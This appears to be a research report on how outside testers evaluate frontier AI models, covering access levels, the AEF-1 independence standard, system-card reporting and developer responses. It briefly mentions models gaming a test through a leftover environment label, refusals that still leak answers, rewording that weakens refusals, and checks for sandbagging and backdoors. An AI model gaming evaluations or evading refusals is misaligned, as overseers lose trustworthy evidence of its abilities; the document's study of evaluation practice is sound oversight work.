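Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start. So the experiment does not show that a customer could do the same to a real company with the public version. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still told organizations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The advice seems sensible, because the safeguards could fail or another developer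 could release a similar model without them.

Zero Energy was the institute's hardest range, so testers will need a harder network, or one with active defenders, to measure how much better GPT-6.2 Astra is than its predecessor.

### Private tests and public ones

Irregular justifies its suites mainly by arguing that public benchmarks are too easy and artificial. Independent researchers partly agree. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) found that a model can know a great deal about security without being able to attack or defend a system. *PACEbench* also argues that existing benchmarks lack real-world complexity.

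But both teams responded by building more realistic benchmarks of their own. PACEbench includes chains of several flaws and active defences, and CAIBench includes simulated networks. Outsiders that aren't commercial suppliers can also build realistic targets, as the government's Zero Energy range shows. Security firms probably have an advantage with equipment that is expensive to maintain. FrontierCyber needs racks of real phones that Irregular can reset to the same state after every run, and few university groups would want to maintain those.

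Secrecy is a stronger argument for private tests than realism is, because solutions to public challenges and descriptions of old flaws end up in training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at its lowest reasoning setting, and OpenAI suspected that memorization had inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw in the same software and succeeded with that. OpenAI then built a version that used only flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. On this version the score fell to 39%, according to noze. Harder flaws or different scoring may explain some of the drop, but a gap this large suggests that the public score had become nearly useless.

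A big advantage of public benchmarks is that other people can find their mistakes. When OpenAI used SEC-bench Pro, a public test of finding flaws in browser software, it found that the grading program could not reliably determine whether a model had identified the right flaw. OpenAI wrote a better grader and told the benchmark's maintainers. If Irregular's graders had a similar fault, probably only Irregular or one of its customers would notice. Nobody else can check whether the evasion challenges are fair, whether ten scenarios are a representative sample, or why the difficulty ratings were so strange.

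Irregular has reduced the problem a little by publishing its methods and, in December 2025, the details of one Atomic challenge, a cryptography problem called Spell Bound. FrontierCyber also produces evidence that outsiders can eventually verify, because when a model finds a new flaw in real software, the developer can reproduce it and issue a patch. A patch is much better evidence of ability than a percentage on a secret test. By December 2025, Irregular's systems had already found three such flaws in the programs Soft Serve and QuickJS, and the developers of both have fixed them.

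Patches confirm only a model's successes, though. A developer arguing that its model is safe will point to the failures, such as the seven unsolved Elite challenges, and the public has to trust Irregular that those tests were fair and gave the model enough time. Irregular could make its results easier to trust by publishing more challenges once the best models solve them every time, since it would lose little by doing so. It could also let a second group, perhaps a government institute, rerun a sample of its private challenges.

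## 2025–2026: contracts, access and standards of independence

An outside tester can build a hard, fair test and still learn little if it gets the wrong version of the model or has only three days to run it. The contract determines what the tester may examine, who chooses the methods, how long the work lasts and who approves the published report. Testers usually sign non-disclosure agreements, so the public knows these contracts mostly from the two sides' general descriptions.

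According to the Frontier Model Forum's August 2025 account of developers' practice, who controls the testing method depends largely on the purpose of the work. A tester hired to confirm the developer's results can criticise the developer's tests but doesn't replace them, while one hired for an independent check chooses or builds its own tests.

The Forum is cautious about access. It thinks a representative version of the model and existing documents may be enough for an independent check, and that a version with less safety training "may potentially be helpful". Testers should get "only the minimum information necessary" and must show they can keep secrets before receiving any. The Forum sets no minimum length for a test and does not say who controls publication.

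Giving people only the information they need is ordinary security practice, but it is awkward here because the developer has to judge what the tester needs before the tester has found anything. For example, a tester who doesn't know that the developer tried to remove virology papers from the training data may not think to check whether the removal worked.

### What testers have received

In the best-documented cases, testers sent queries to a late snapshot on the developer's servers. Some also had a version without filters or refusals. They rarely learned much about how the developer had trained the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators still got days more often than weeks. Their figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is in the table, along with examples from the specialist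 trade:

| Tester | Model | What the tester had | Time | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual experts | GPT-4 (2022–2023) | Several versions, one with minimal safety measures | 10 to 40 hours each | About $100 an hour for most |
| Irregular (as Pattern Labs) | GPT-5 (2025) | Early snapshots, with and without safeguards | | |
| Outside assessors | gpt-oss (2025) | OpenAI's methods and results, on paper | Several weeks | Hired by OpenAI |
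| Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Access before release | Less than a week | |
| 10a Labs | Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | The model behind Fable 5's safeguards | 20 hours of testing | |
| SecureBio | GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | Several snapshots and a helpful-only version | SecureBio's policy is to publish this | SecureBio's policy is to publish this |
| Gray Swan | GPT-6 Astra (2026) | A version with safeguards on | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
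| Irregular | GPT-6 Astra (2026) | A version without public internet access | Test dates undisclosed | |

"Undisclosed" means that the published account omits the detail, not necessarily that anyone has kept it secret. OpenAI's general policy on compensation does not show what any particular assessor accepted.

The public record often gives only the hours testers worked or the days they had access, not both. Twenty hours of work can fit into three days or stretch over a month. The longer period is usually better, because a tester who notices something odd on the third day has time to follow it up. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less can use existing tests and find the obvious problems, but usually cannot design new tests, build software around the model or repeat runs that failed.

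### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels, which they derive from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Each level includes everything in the one before it:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to snapshots and helpful-only versions, with the model's reasoning visible and filters that the tester can switch off | Broad topics in the training data, the system prompt, how the safeguards work, and brief statements about the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
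| AL2 | Fine-tuning, sampling settings, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Tool settings and detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | The model's internal calculations and direct access to the filters | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. Fine-tuning is further training, which a tester can use to bring out abilities that refusals normally conceal. Log-probabilities show how likely the model was to produce each possible next piece of text.

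Log-probabilities can save a tester a lot of time. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering a dangerous multiple-choice question correctly. If a tester asks the question 100 times, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points, so the tester will usually count between 4 and 16 correct answers. With log-probabilities, the tester can read the 10% from a single query. This works for short answers but not for a long hacking task, where the model makes thousands of choices and the tester has to run the whole task.

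AL3 allows tests that are impossible without access to a model's internals, such as looking for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming, or altering its internal state to see whether a hidden ability appears. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had used this kind of access to test a closed frontier model. The embedded evaluators who began working inside developers later that year have access closer to an employee's.

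For its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio had both snapshots and a helpful-only version, the main elements of AL1's model access. Apollo and the UK institute had much less time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 than AL1 calls for. Gray Swan had a version of GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, which is nominally below AL1 but was the right version for testing those safeguards. The levels describe how much a tester could examine, and a higher level is better only if the tester's question requires it.

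More of one kind of access can also partly make up for less of another. For example, log-probabilities can give a tester with little time more precise results. But a tester with four days can make little use of a thousand pages of internal reports, and backdoors (hidden behaviors set off by a secret trigger) are hard to find by asking the model questions, even with ample time and documentation.

The levels probably understate what some testers get, because the paper relies on public information. Still, Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days of access, or more information about training data than AL1 includes. They found that OpenAI and Anthropic had given the UK and US government institutes several versions of their filters and details of how the filters worked. No specialist firm in the table is on record as receiving that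 much.

### Why developers limit access

Security is the most serious reason for developers to limit testers' access. A dishonest tester, or anyone who stole a tester's login, could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Researchers have also used log-probabilities to work out part of a model's internal structure, which developers treat as a trade secret. Several specialist testers work for competing developers. Irregular, for example, has tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so each company has to trust it not to pass its know-how to the other.

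Charnock and colleagues reply that inspectors in other industries routinely handle similar secrets. Developers can keep the model on their own servers, issue accounts that expire, log their activity and let testers read sensitive documents in a supervised room. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, likewise recommend controlled access to a model's internals, with several layers of defence against insiders and hackers. Developers have also shown some interest in such schemes. Google supported a project in which RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, matched kinds of access to the security risks they create.

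These precautions seem sufficient for AL2, which Charnock and colleagues consider "clearly within reach". OpenAI offered fine-tuning and log-probabilities to ordinary customers in 2023, so it is hard to argue that a vetted tester under contract can never have them. The case for caution is stronger at AL3, where a mistake might let someone reconstruct part of the model.

But close supervision can undermine a test, because a developer that records every query learns which weaknesses the tester is looking for and sees questions the tester wants to keep private. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much control over evaluators' access, notes or records could damage their independence, or at least its credibility.

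Technology might let evaluators and developers keep their secrets from each other. In a trial with Google DeepMind, an outside evaluator tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with prompts that Google could not see. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the partners published their method but not the model's score. An earlier demonstration with Anthropic and the UK institute used GPT-2, a tiny model from 2019, and five rows of biology data. The approach is promising, but neither exercise is public evidence that it works for a months-long investigation of a frontier model.

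Developers also have practical reasons to limit testers' access. Staff must set up accounts, answer questions and supervise the work, often just before a launch, when everyone is busy. A long test may delay the launch, or the model may change so much in four weeks that the results no longer apply. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with testers and using standard terms to shorten negotiations.

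Release schedules are tight, but they sometimes leave enough time for a proper test. GPT-6 Astra followed GPT-5.6 Sol by about two months, so a 20-day test would have taken nearly half the working days between the two releases. But OpenAI knew almost four weeks before Astra's release that the model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, so a version worth testing already existed. OpenAI could have given testers that version and asked them to repeat the most important tests on the final one.

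Security is a decent reason to withhold a model's internals, but it hardly explains giving a tester five days instead of 20 under the same precautions. Longer testing mostly means more expense and inconvenience for the developer. If a model might help with a biological attack, a few more weeks seem justified to get a better answer.

Even so, access may become harder to get. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds AI safety work, expects rising security requirements to add to the constraints testers already face. The Future of Life Institute (2026) is more hopeful about Europe, where draft rules would let the regulator's evaluators inspect model weights.

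### AEF-1 and how SecureBio applies it

The Frontier Model Forum noted in its description of developers' practices that outside testing had no technical standards yet. Four months later, on December 4, 2025, AEF-1 was published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. AEF-1's 26 authors include Miles Brundage and SecureBio's Seth Donoughe, so testers and people close to them largely wrote their own rules, though they knew from experience where contracts go wrong.

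AEF-1 lists minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. It is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist of questions for the evaluator to answer.

The access condition is that the evaluator had "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises this as at least open-ended queries and ideally access to the model's internals, with enough time and computing power to explore and repeat tests. AEF-1 also recommends that evaluators get relevant information about training, the system prompt, known weaknesses and the developer's own results. If customers can fine-tune the model, evaluators should be able to too.

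The access a tester needs depends on whether it is judging a model's safeguards or its underlying ability, and SecureBio requests a suitable version of the model for each. It publishes which version it used for each test and how long it had access. If the access was too limited to judge a danger, SecureBio says so and explains how this may have affected its conclusion.

Section 2.2 of AEF-1 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The evaluator can still accept the developer's money. SecureBio sometimes does, but never accepts payment that depends on the results. A ban on such payment removes the most direct incentive to please the developer, though a tester that needs next year's contract to pay its staff still has a less direct one.

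Under section 2.4, evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest. The checklist covers ownership stakes, including those held by a competitor of the developer, and whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. SecureBio has a separate conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose relevant conflicts besides funding.

AEF-1 also requires that evaluators control the scope and methods of their evaluations and the presentation of their results. SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and writing in its public reports. When results are suitable for publication, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that readers don't have to rely on a few sentences in a system card. It also publishes corrections when it finds an error or changes its mind.

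SecureBio removes confidential business information at a developer's request but not unflattering findings, a policy that could conflict with OpenAI's right to approve publications for accuracy. For example, a tester might write that a model gives experts meaningful help when the developer thinks the help is slight. The disagreement may be about interpretation or about fact, but a developer with approval rights can treat it as a factual one. A safer rule would let the developer attach its objection without changing the tester's wording.

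Evaluators must describe their methods and results in enough detail for readers to interpret them, except for material too dangerous to publish. When SecureBio removes something, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

Outsiders can check some of these promises by reading SecureBio's reports, but they can't tell whether a developer privately pressed for gentler wording or whether SecureBio gave in. A published standard still makes it easier for a tester to refuse such requests, because the tester can point to a rule it follows with every developer.

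### Gaps in the conflict rules

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 makes evaluations look more independent than they are. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the checklist's employment question covers only simultaneous work, so it misses someone who left the developer last month or has a job offer from it. In METR's assessment of Anthropic before its stock-market listing, the answer to this question was "No", although one evaluator was talking to Anthropic about a job.

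Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this case, so the evaluators did not hide the talks. The answer was also correct, but only because the question was too narrow. Scientific journals ask a better question. *PNAS*, for example, treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months.

AEF-1 also bars the developer whose model is being tested from controlling the assessor, but it does not expressly bar a rival from doing so. Bak-Coleman cites Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the assessment. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but readers might doubt a negative finding about OpenAI because of a rival's investment, just as they might doubt a favorable one because of OpenAI's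 money.

Most of these gaps would be easy to close. The AI Evaluator Forum could add a look-back period of two or four years and ask about job talks and past consulting. Automatically excluding anyone with such ties would be a mistake, because so few people understand both frontier models and virology or hacking that many of the best have worked for a developer. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology use a sensible compromise for their guidelines, letting panel members with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

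Bak-Coleman also objects that donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. This matters for nonprofits that refuse developers' money and so rely on other funders. A foundation whose wealth depends on one developer's share price may be no more neutral than the developer itself.

### Independence without a right of access

AEF-1 helps readers judge a completed evaluation, but it does not give anyone the right to conduct one. Adan and colleagues observe that it assumes the evaluator already has enough access. If a developer refuses to let SecureBio test a model, SecureBio will have no evaluation report in which to say so, and the public may never learn that it asked.

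Developers can also choose among testers. A company that dislikes one group's conclusions can hire another for the next model without giving a reason, and both evaluations could meet every condition in AEF-1. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims depend entirely on developers' own tests or on vendors they select. This is a fair description of most private testing before release, but "entirely" is too strong, because government institutes test some models and anyone can test a model after its release.

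A tester that wants access to the next model therefore has a reason to criticize the current one less harshly. Nobody has to threaten the tester, and it may not notice that it has softened its wording. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with this incentive, and he seems to be right. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, with its 66% refusal rate on high-risk prompts, is evidence that testers do publish unwelcome results, but it does not show how many others have held back.

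Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over the design of an evaluation from authority over the infrastructure it needs, such as computing power, funding and the model itself. In the 12 African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure were at most partly independent. They count credits from an AI company as only partial control, because the company can withdraw them.

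By that standard, no private tester of an unreleased model is fully independent. SecureBio can choose all the questions and write the whole report, but OpenAI still decides whether SecureBio gets access to a model and for how long. The comparison is loose because the African projects mostly faced different problems, such as a shortage of computing power. But the distinction still explains why better rules about methods and publication do not solve the problem of access.

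A good contract can partly protect a tester's independence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends agreements that cover access rights, information handling, independence and legal protection for evaluators. A tester with a two-year contract that guarantees access to every major model would have much less to fear from one critical report than a tester who waits for an invitation before each launch.

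The same paper suggests rotating evaluators, because people who work with a company for years may grow too comfortable with it. Rotation is common sense in auditing, but it could backfire if the developer controls it, since the company could use it as a pretext to remove its harshest critic. An outside body would have to choose the replacement, perhaps the clearinghouse proposed by the Federation of American Scientists, which would accredit and fund evaluators.

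The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter published in September 2026 and eventually signed by more than 200 people, calls on every frontier developer to admit several evaluation organizations and let them publish their disagreements. Its conflict-of-interest rules are stricter than a ban on control by the developer, because they would disqualify organizations with other significant commercial business with frontier developers. That might exclude a security firm that tests a company's models and also sells it protection for them. Developers can ignore the letter, as they can AEF-1, unless a law or contract obliges them to let testers in.

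## 2025–2026: how outside results appear in system cards, and what follows

A tester may control its own report, but most people who hear about its work will read the developer's version in a system card. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 public system cards to the organizations behind them. Developers did 68% of the evaluations themselves. Others did the remaining 166 or so, and the same few outside organizations appear in different developers' system cards.

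### From a section to a sentence

System cards are most informative when they give each tester a section under its own name. OpenAI does this in the GPT-6 Astra card for SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. The UK institute's section includes a paragraph on limitations, mainly that it had little time and could not complete some tests of the model working as an agent. The sections on the three private testers have no such paragraph, so readers cannot tell whether those testers also had little time.

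A system card can have a named section on an outside tester's work without giving numerical results. For example, OpenAI's summary of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's biological tests of GPT-5.5 included no scores.

A developer may instead report a score on a test that an outsider built, and the outsider may never have seen the model. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 60 questions it had written with Gryphon Scientific, which by then had been part of Deloitte for more than two years.

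Some system cards mention outside experts only briefly. In the card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training for the life sciences, OpenAI credits unnamed "industry experts" with helping to design and evaluate the model. In the Astra card, OpenAI similarly reports consulting 14 outside experts when it set thresholds for three new biology tests, but does not identify them or report whether they agreed.

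A system card that leaves out outside results is the hardest to interpret. The developer may not have asked anyone to test the model, the tester may have declined, or the two may have disagreed about what to publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that an exit clause in a contract can let a developer keep bad findings private, so that the public learns only that a review took place.

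### OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI

Developers differ in how they use these forms. The Google entry below comes from Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, and is at least a year older than the OpenAI one:

| Developer | Model | How specialist testers appear |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Separate sections on SecureBio, Irregular and Gray Swan, and scores on tests built with SecureBio and Gryphon |
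| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) | A team exercise by Frontier Design Group, and scores on virology tasks built with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | Scores on SecureBio's virology questions |
| Reflection AI | Beam (2026) | Scores on SecureBio's tests, a planning trial with a marking scheme by Nemesys Insights, and a reference to an outside chemical assessment |

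OpenAI's layout is the easiest to check because readers can see where the tester's findings begin and end, and can look for the tester's own report. Anthropic describes some exercises in more detail, but it works outside results into its own argument about risk, so readers have more trouble separating the tester's conclusions from Anthropic's interpretation of them. According to the reference page *SecureBio*, Anthropic had already used virology tasks built with the same three organizations for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview.

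Google may have become more open since Gemini 2.5 Pro. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) advised Google DeepMind to be more transparent about outside tests for dangerous abilities and to publish results for models without safeguards. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI with fuller safety frameworks, but found that the frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

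### Eight days with GPT-5.5

SecureBio tested two snapshots of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026. Besides running its automated tests, it had three scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, question the snapshots for about 22 hours. SecureBio then published its own report, and OpenAI gave the work five paragraphs in its system card, so readers can compare the two accounts:

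| Subject | SecureBio's report | OpenAI's card |
|---|---|---|
| Help for experts planning something sophisticated | A critical concern | Kept almost word for word |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Uncertain, because SecureBio did not test it systematically | Kept |
| Knowledge tests | Four scores with margins of error | Shortened to a statement that the model beat all the experts |
| Caution compared with GPT-5.4 | "Consistent with" GPT-5.4 | "Stronger guardrails" than the previous leading model |
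| Innocent rewording of a request | Weakened some refusals | Left out |
| Refusals that contained part of the answer | Found in automated tests and in conversation | Left out |
| BioTIER refusal test | Inconclusive | Left out |
| Match with the released model | Not discussed | Slight differences, with a rerun planned |

OpenAI kept the most uncomfortable conclusion, which a developer trying to hide bad news would have cut first. It also usefully disclosed that SecureBio had not tested the exact model customers could buy.

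The disagreement about caution is more troubling. SecureBio's published evidence does not show that GPT-5.5 had stronger guardrails than GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 refused fewer of the high-risk prompts on BioTIER, but SecureBio drew no conclusion from this because only GPT-5.4 had its filters on. Its scientists also had trouble comparing the two by hand because the models' guardrails differed. OpenAI may have worked from an earlier draft of SecureBio's findings, or may have meant something narrower by "guardrails", but neither organization explains the discrepancy.

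The omissions matter because counting refusals alone would have made the model look safer than it was. In one protein-design task, the model declined to recommend a tool for a purpose that could be harmful, then listed several correct tools as general information. In another, it said in every run that it was refusing, but still earned credit for parts of the answer.

OpenAI had good reason not to describe the wording that weakened refusals, since the details might help an attacker. It could still have reported, as SecureBio did, that rewording sometimes worked, without giving the wording. Readers of the card learn that SecureBio was unsure about jailbreaks, but "we did not test this" is a milder warning than "we were not trying very hard and it sometimes worked".

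The GPT-5.5 case is a good argument for SecureBio's policy of publishing its own reports. Some testers have less freedom to publish. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. By contrast, four developers gave up any right to approve METR's broader Frontier Risk Report, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, but METR acknowledged that the report left out some supporting context without marking each gap.

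### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published more numbers in its next card, for GPT-5.6 Sol, including SecureBio's scores on all four knowledge tests. OpenAI also described the model's help in stronger terms than SecureBio did in its public summary. SecureBio wrote of "meaningful" uplift for experts, while OpenAI reported that the model could give "substantial" uplift to some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience.

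OpenAI's section on SecureBio did not include the finding that the model refused only 66% of high-risk prompts, probably because SecureBio ran that test after the model's limited release. But OpenAI revised the Astra system card on three dates in its first month, once to correct health scores, so it could add a late safety result too.

Timing does not as easily explain what the Astra card leaves out. OpenAI wrote that SecureBio had examined the model's refusals and questioned it by hand, but OpenAI reported only SecureBio's findings about the model's abilities. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reported that, by its own count, GPT-6 Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe biological prompts, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

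SecureBio's figure for the same model was 66%, which is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 94.3% because the prompts differed and OpenAI counted safe responses, which need not be refusals. People who read only the system card will not see the lower figure.

In all three cards, SecureBio's findings about what the model could do fared better than its findings about weak refusals. Three cards from one developer are too few to establish a general rule. It would be unfair to call the selection simple flattery, because a high score on a test of dangerous knowledge is bad news for safety. But such a score is also good advertising for a model that OpenAI sells to scientists, while a weak refusal rate has no similar benefit.

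OpenAI also shortened Irregular's work, but the omission mattered less. OpenAI left out Irregular's warning that GPT-6 Astra posed a meaningful danger to real systems, and kept the more reassuring observation that the model had not broken into a fully hardened target. But OpenAI had itself given the model its highest cybersecurity rating, so hardly anyone would have thought the model was harmless.

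Scores from different system cards may also not be comparable. In June, OpenAI reported that a helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 85% on SecureBio's test of rebuilding published biological AI tools. In September, it gave Sol 69% "across the same six tasks" as Astra, whose helpful-only version reached 83%. Astra's score is 14 points above Sol's September figure but 2 points below its June figure. The task sets or the versions of Sol probably differed. OpenAI does not explain the change beside the new figure, and a reader with only one of the cards would not know that Sol's score had changed.

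### The STREAM comparison

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is an attempt to fix this sort of problem for chemical and biological question sets and tasks. Its authors, two of them from SecureBio, consulted 23 experts and drew up criteria in six groups:

- **Threat:** which danger the test concerns, what result would be worrying, and an example question
- **Construction:** how many questions there are, what type they are, and how the answers are marked
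- **Elicitation:** which version of the model took the test, with which safeguards and tools
- **Results:** typical scores and how uncertain they are
- **Comparison:** how people did on the same test, or why there is no human baseline
- **Interpretation:** what the developer concludes, what evidence would have changed its mind, how long it had to study the results, and who disagreed

If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent third party and publish that party's statement instead. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a thorough description of a useless test would score well.

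In October 2025, Reed and two colleagues, who had all helped to write STREAM, applied it to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers graded most of the tests independently, all three settled disagreements together, and the companies could object. The developers had published these reports before STREAM existed, so low marks do not mean that a developer broke a promise. The three reports were also among the most detailed of their time. Some other companies had published nothing about their flagship models, or too little to grade.

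Many of the graded tests came from specialist testers, including SecureBio, Gryphon, Deloitte and Faculty, which had helped Anthropic build short tasks in computational biology. OpenAI met at least part of 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for long questions it built with Gryphon. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

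The developers would have done much better if each had adopted the best practices in the others' reports. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion at least partly, and for eight of those, at least one met it fully. No report met the other seven. Reed and colleagues found no example questions, no full account of elicitation, and no concrete statement of what evidence would have led to a different conclusion.

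All three companies had used versions of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, and each left out different information. Google DeepMind gave margins of error but no human scores. Reed and colleagues added human scores to the company's chemical and biological results and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the other three. Without that comparison, readers could see only that Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than earlier Gemini models.

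OpenAI had used an easier format with one correct choice per question, in which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. Under SecureBio's stricter scoring, o3 got 44% and o1 got 35%. A reader of the o3 report would have thought the new model was no better at virology, when it had improved considerably. OpenAI disclosed the format but did not say that it might hide an improvement.

Anthropic reported a score on 33 private questions that Deloitte wrote about biological weapons. It did not publish any of the questions, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single example with the dangerous words removed, which would give away very little.

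### Whether later cards improved

OpenAI's cards have improved. In April 2026, OpenAI described SecureBio's virology questions in one sentence and mistakenly called the experts' average score, 22.1%, their median. In June, it corrected the mistake, explained the question format and scoring, and said how many experts had set the baseline. It also gave a warning threshold of 31%, about the level of the 80th-percentile expert. These details are most of what was missing from the o3 report.

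In the September card, OpenAI also gave two scores for each of the tests it uses to check whether a model could help novices. One counts refusals as failures and the other counts them as successes. This sounds like bookkeeping, but it can decide the result. On the 60 questions written with Gryphon, GPT-6 Astra's two scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. SecureBio uses a third method and leaves refused questions out:

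| Treatment of the 16 refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 38/60 | 63% |
| Leave them out | 38/44 | 86% |
| Count them as successes | 54/60 | 90% |

OpenAI's threshold on this test is 80%, so a developer that published only the first score could have reported that its model was safely below the threshold. OpenAI made the cautious choice and relied on the last score.

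OpenAI was also frank about a test it was retiring, disclosing a flaw that few readers would have discovered on their own. The model had to pick the one protein out of five that would bind to a target, without knowing that only one was correct. Some unreleased snapshots inferred that there was only one correct answer from a label left in the test environment.

OpenAI still gives no example in its description of the virology test, and it does not state in its biology section how many tests must cross their thresholds before the model's overall rating changes. Between April and June, OpenAI lowered the threshold for the protein test from 50% to 30% and raised the one for a DNA-design test from 80% to 90%, citing a survey of 20 experts and its own specialists. No model was near either threshold, so the changes affected no results. Had a model scored 85% on the DNA-design test, the change would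 have decided whether the result counted as a warning, which is why STREAM asks developers to state whether they fixed their criteria in advance.

Reed and colleagues gave Anthropic credit for publishing thresholds for individual tests in 2025, and Anthropic still published them for Mythos 5.1. Their overall impression was that reports were becoming more detailed. OpenAI's recent cards support this, though only a full regrading of the 2026 cards could show whether the industry as a whole has improved.

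### Do developers act on the findings?

A developer can report an outside finding perfectly and still do nothing about it. Casper, Singh and colleagues looked for evidence of action in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. They collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed down the findings:

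| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Of these, findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of these, findings with a specific and proportionate public response | 25 |
| Findings without one | 154 (86.0% of 179) |

A finding counted as adverse only if it suggested a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. This test is fair because it holds companies to dangers they have said they care about. A company's action counted as a response only if the company announced a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly connected it to the outside finding.

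Governments did little better. Casper and colleagues documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of these cases involved binding action.

The headline figures combine all three kinds of evaluator, so they do not show how often developers respond to specialist testers. That rate could be higher, because a company is more likely to read results from a tester it invited than an academic paper about its model that it finds online. It could be lower, because hired testers often work under confidentiality agreements and developers may resolve issues with them privately.

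### Fixes without credit

Companies can reply that they often fix problems without announcing it. Testers' accounts support this, as with the gap in GPT-5's safeguards that OpenAI closed for FAR.AI. If a tester finds a fault before launch and the developer repairs it, the fault may never appear in a public report, so a study of public reports will miss some of the best outcomes.

GPT-6 Astra shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether a developer acted on a tester's findings. OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened refusals in areas where earlier models were weak, and that it checks new models against jailbreaks from previous rounds of testing. SecureBio had reported weak refusals in GPT-5.6 Sol a few months earlier. OpenAI may have acted on that report, or it may have found the same weakness in its own tests. Because OpenAI credited nobody, the improvement would not count as a response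 under the definition used by Casper and colleagues, even if SecureBio's finding had prompted all of it.

The figure of 86% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of these findings that developers ignored, and the true share is probably a good deal lower. But even if companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154, that would still leave 77 significant findings, or 43% of the total, without a response. Some of the later ones may have been too recent for a response, since a company had little time to act on a report from August 2026.

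The reply also requires the public to trust the same people whom outside tests are supposed to check. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside tests as additional evidence for claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. A developer that cites favorable outside results as evidence should also explain publicly what it did about the unfavorable ones. It can report that it has fixed a weakness, and that the original tester has confirmed the fix, without revealing how the safeguard works.

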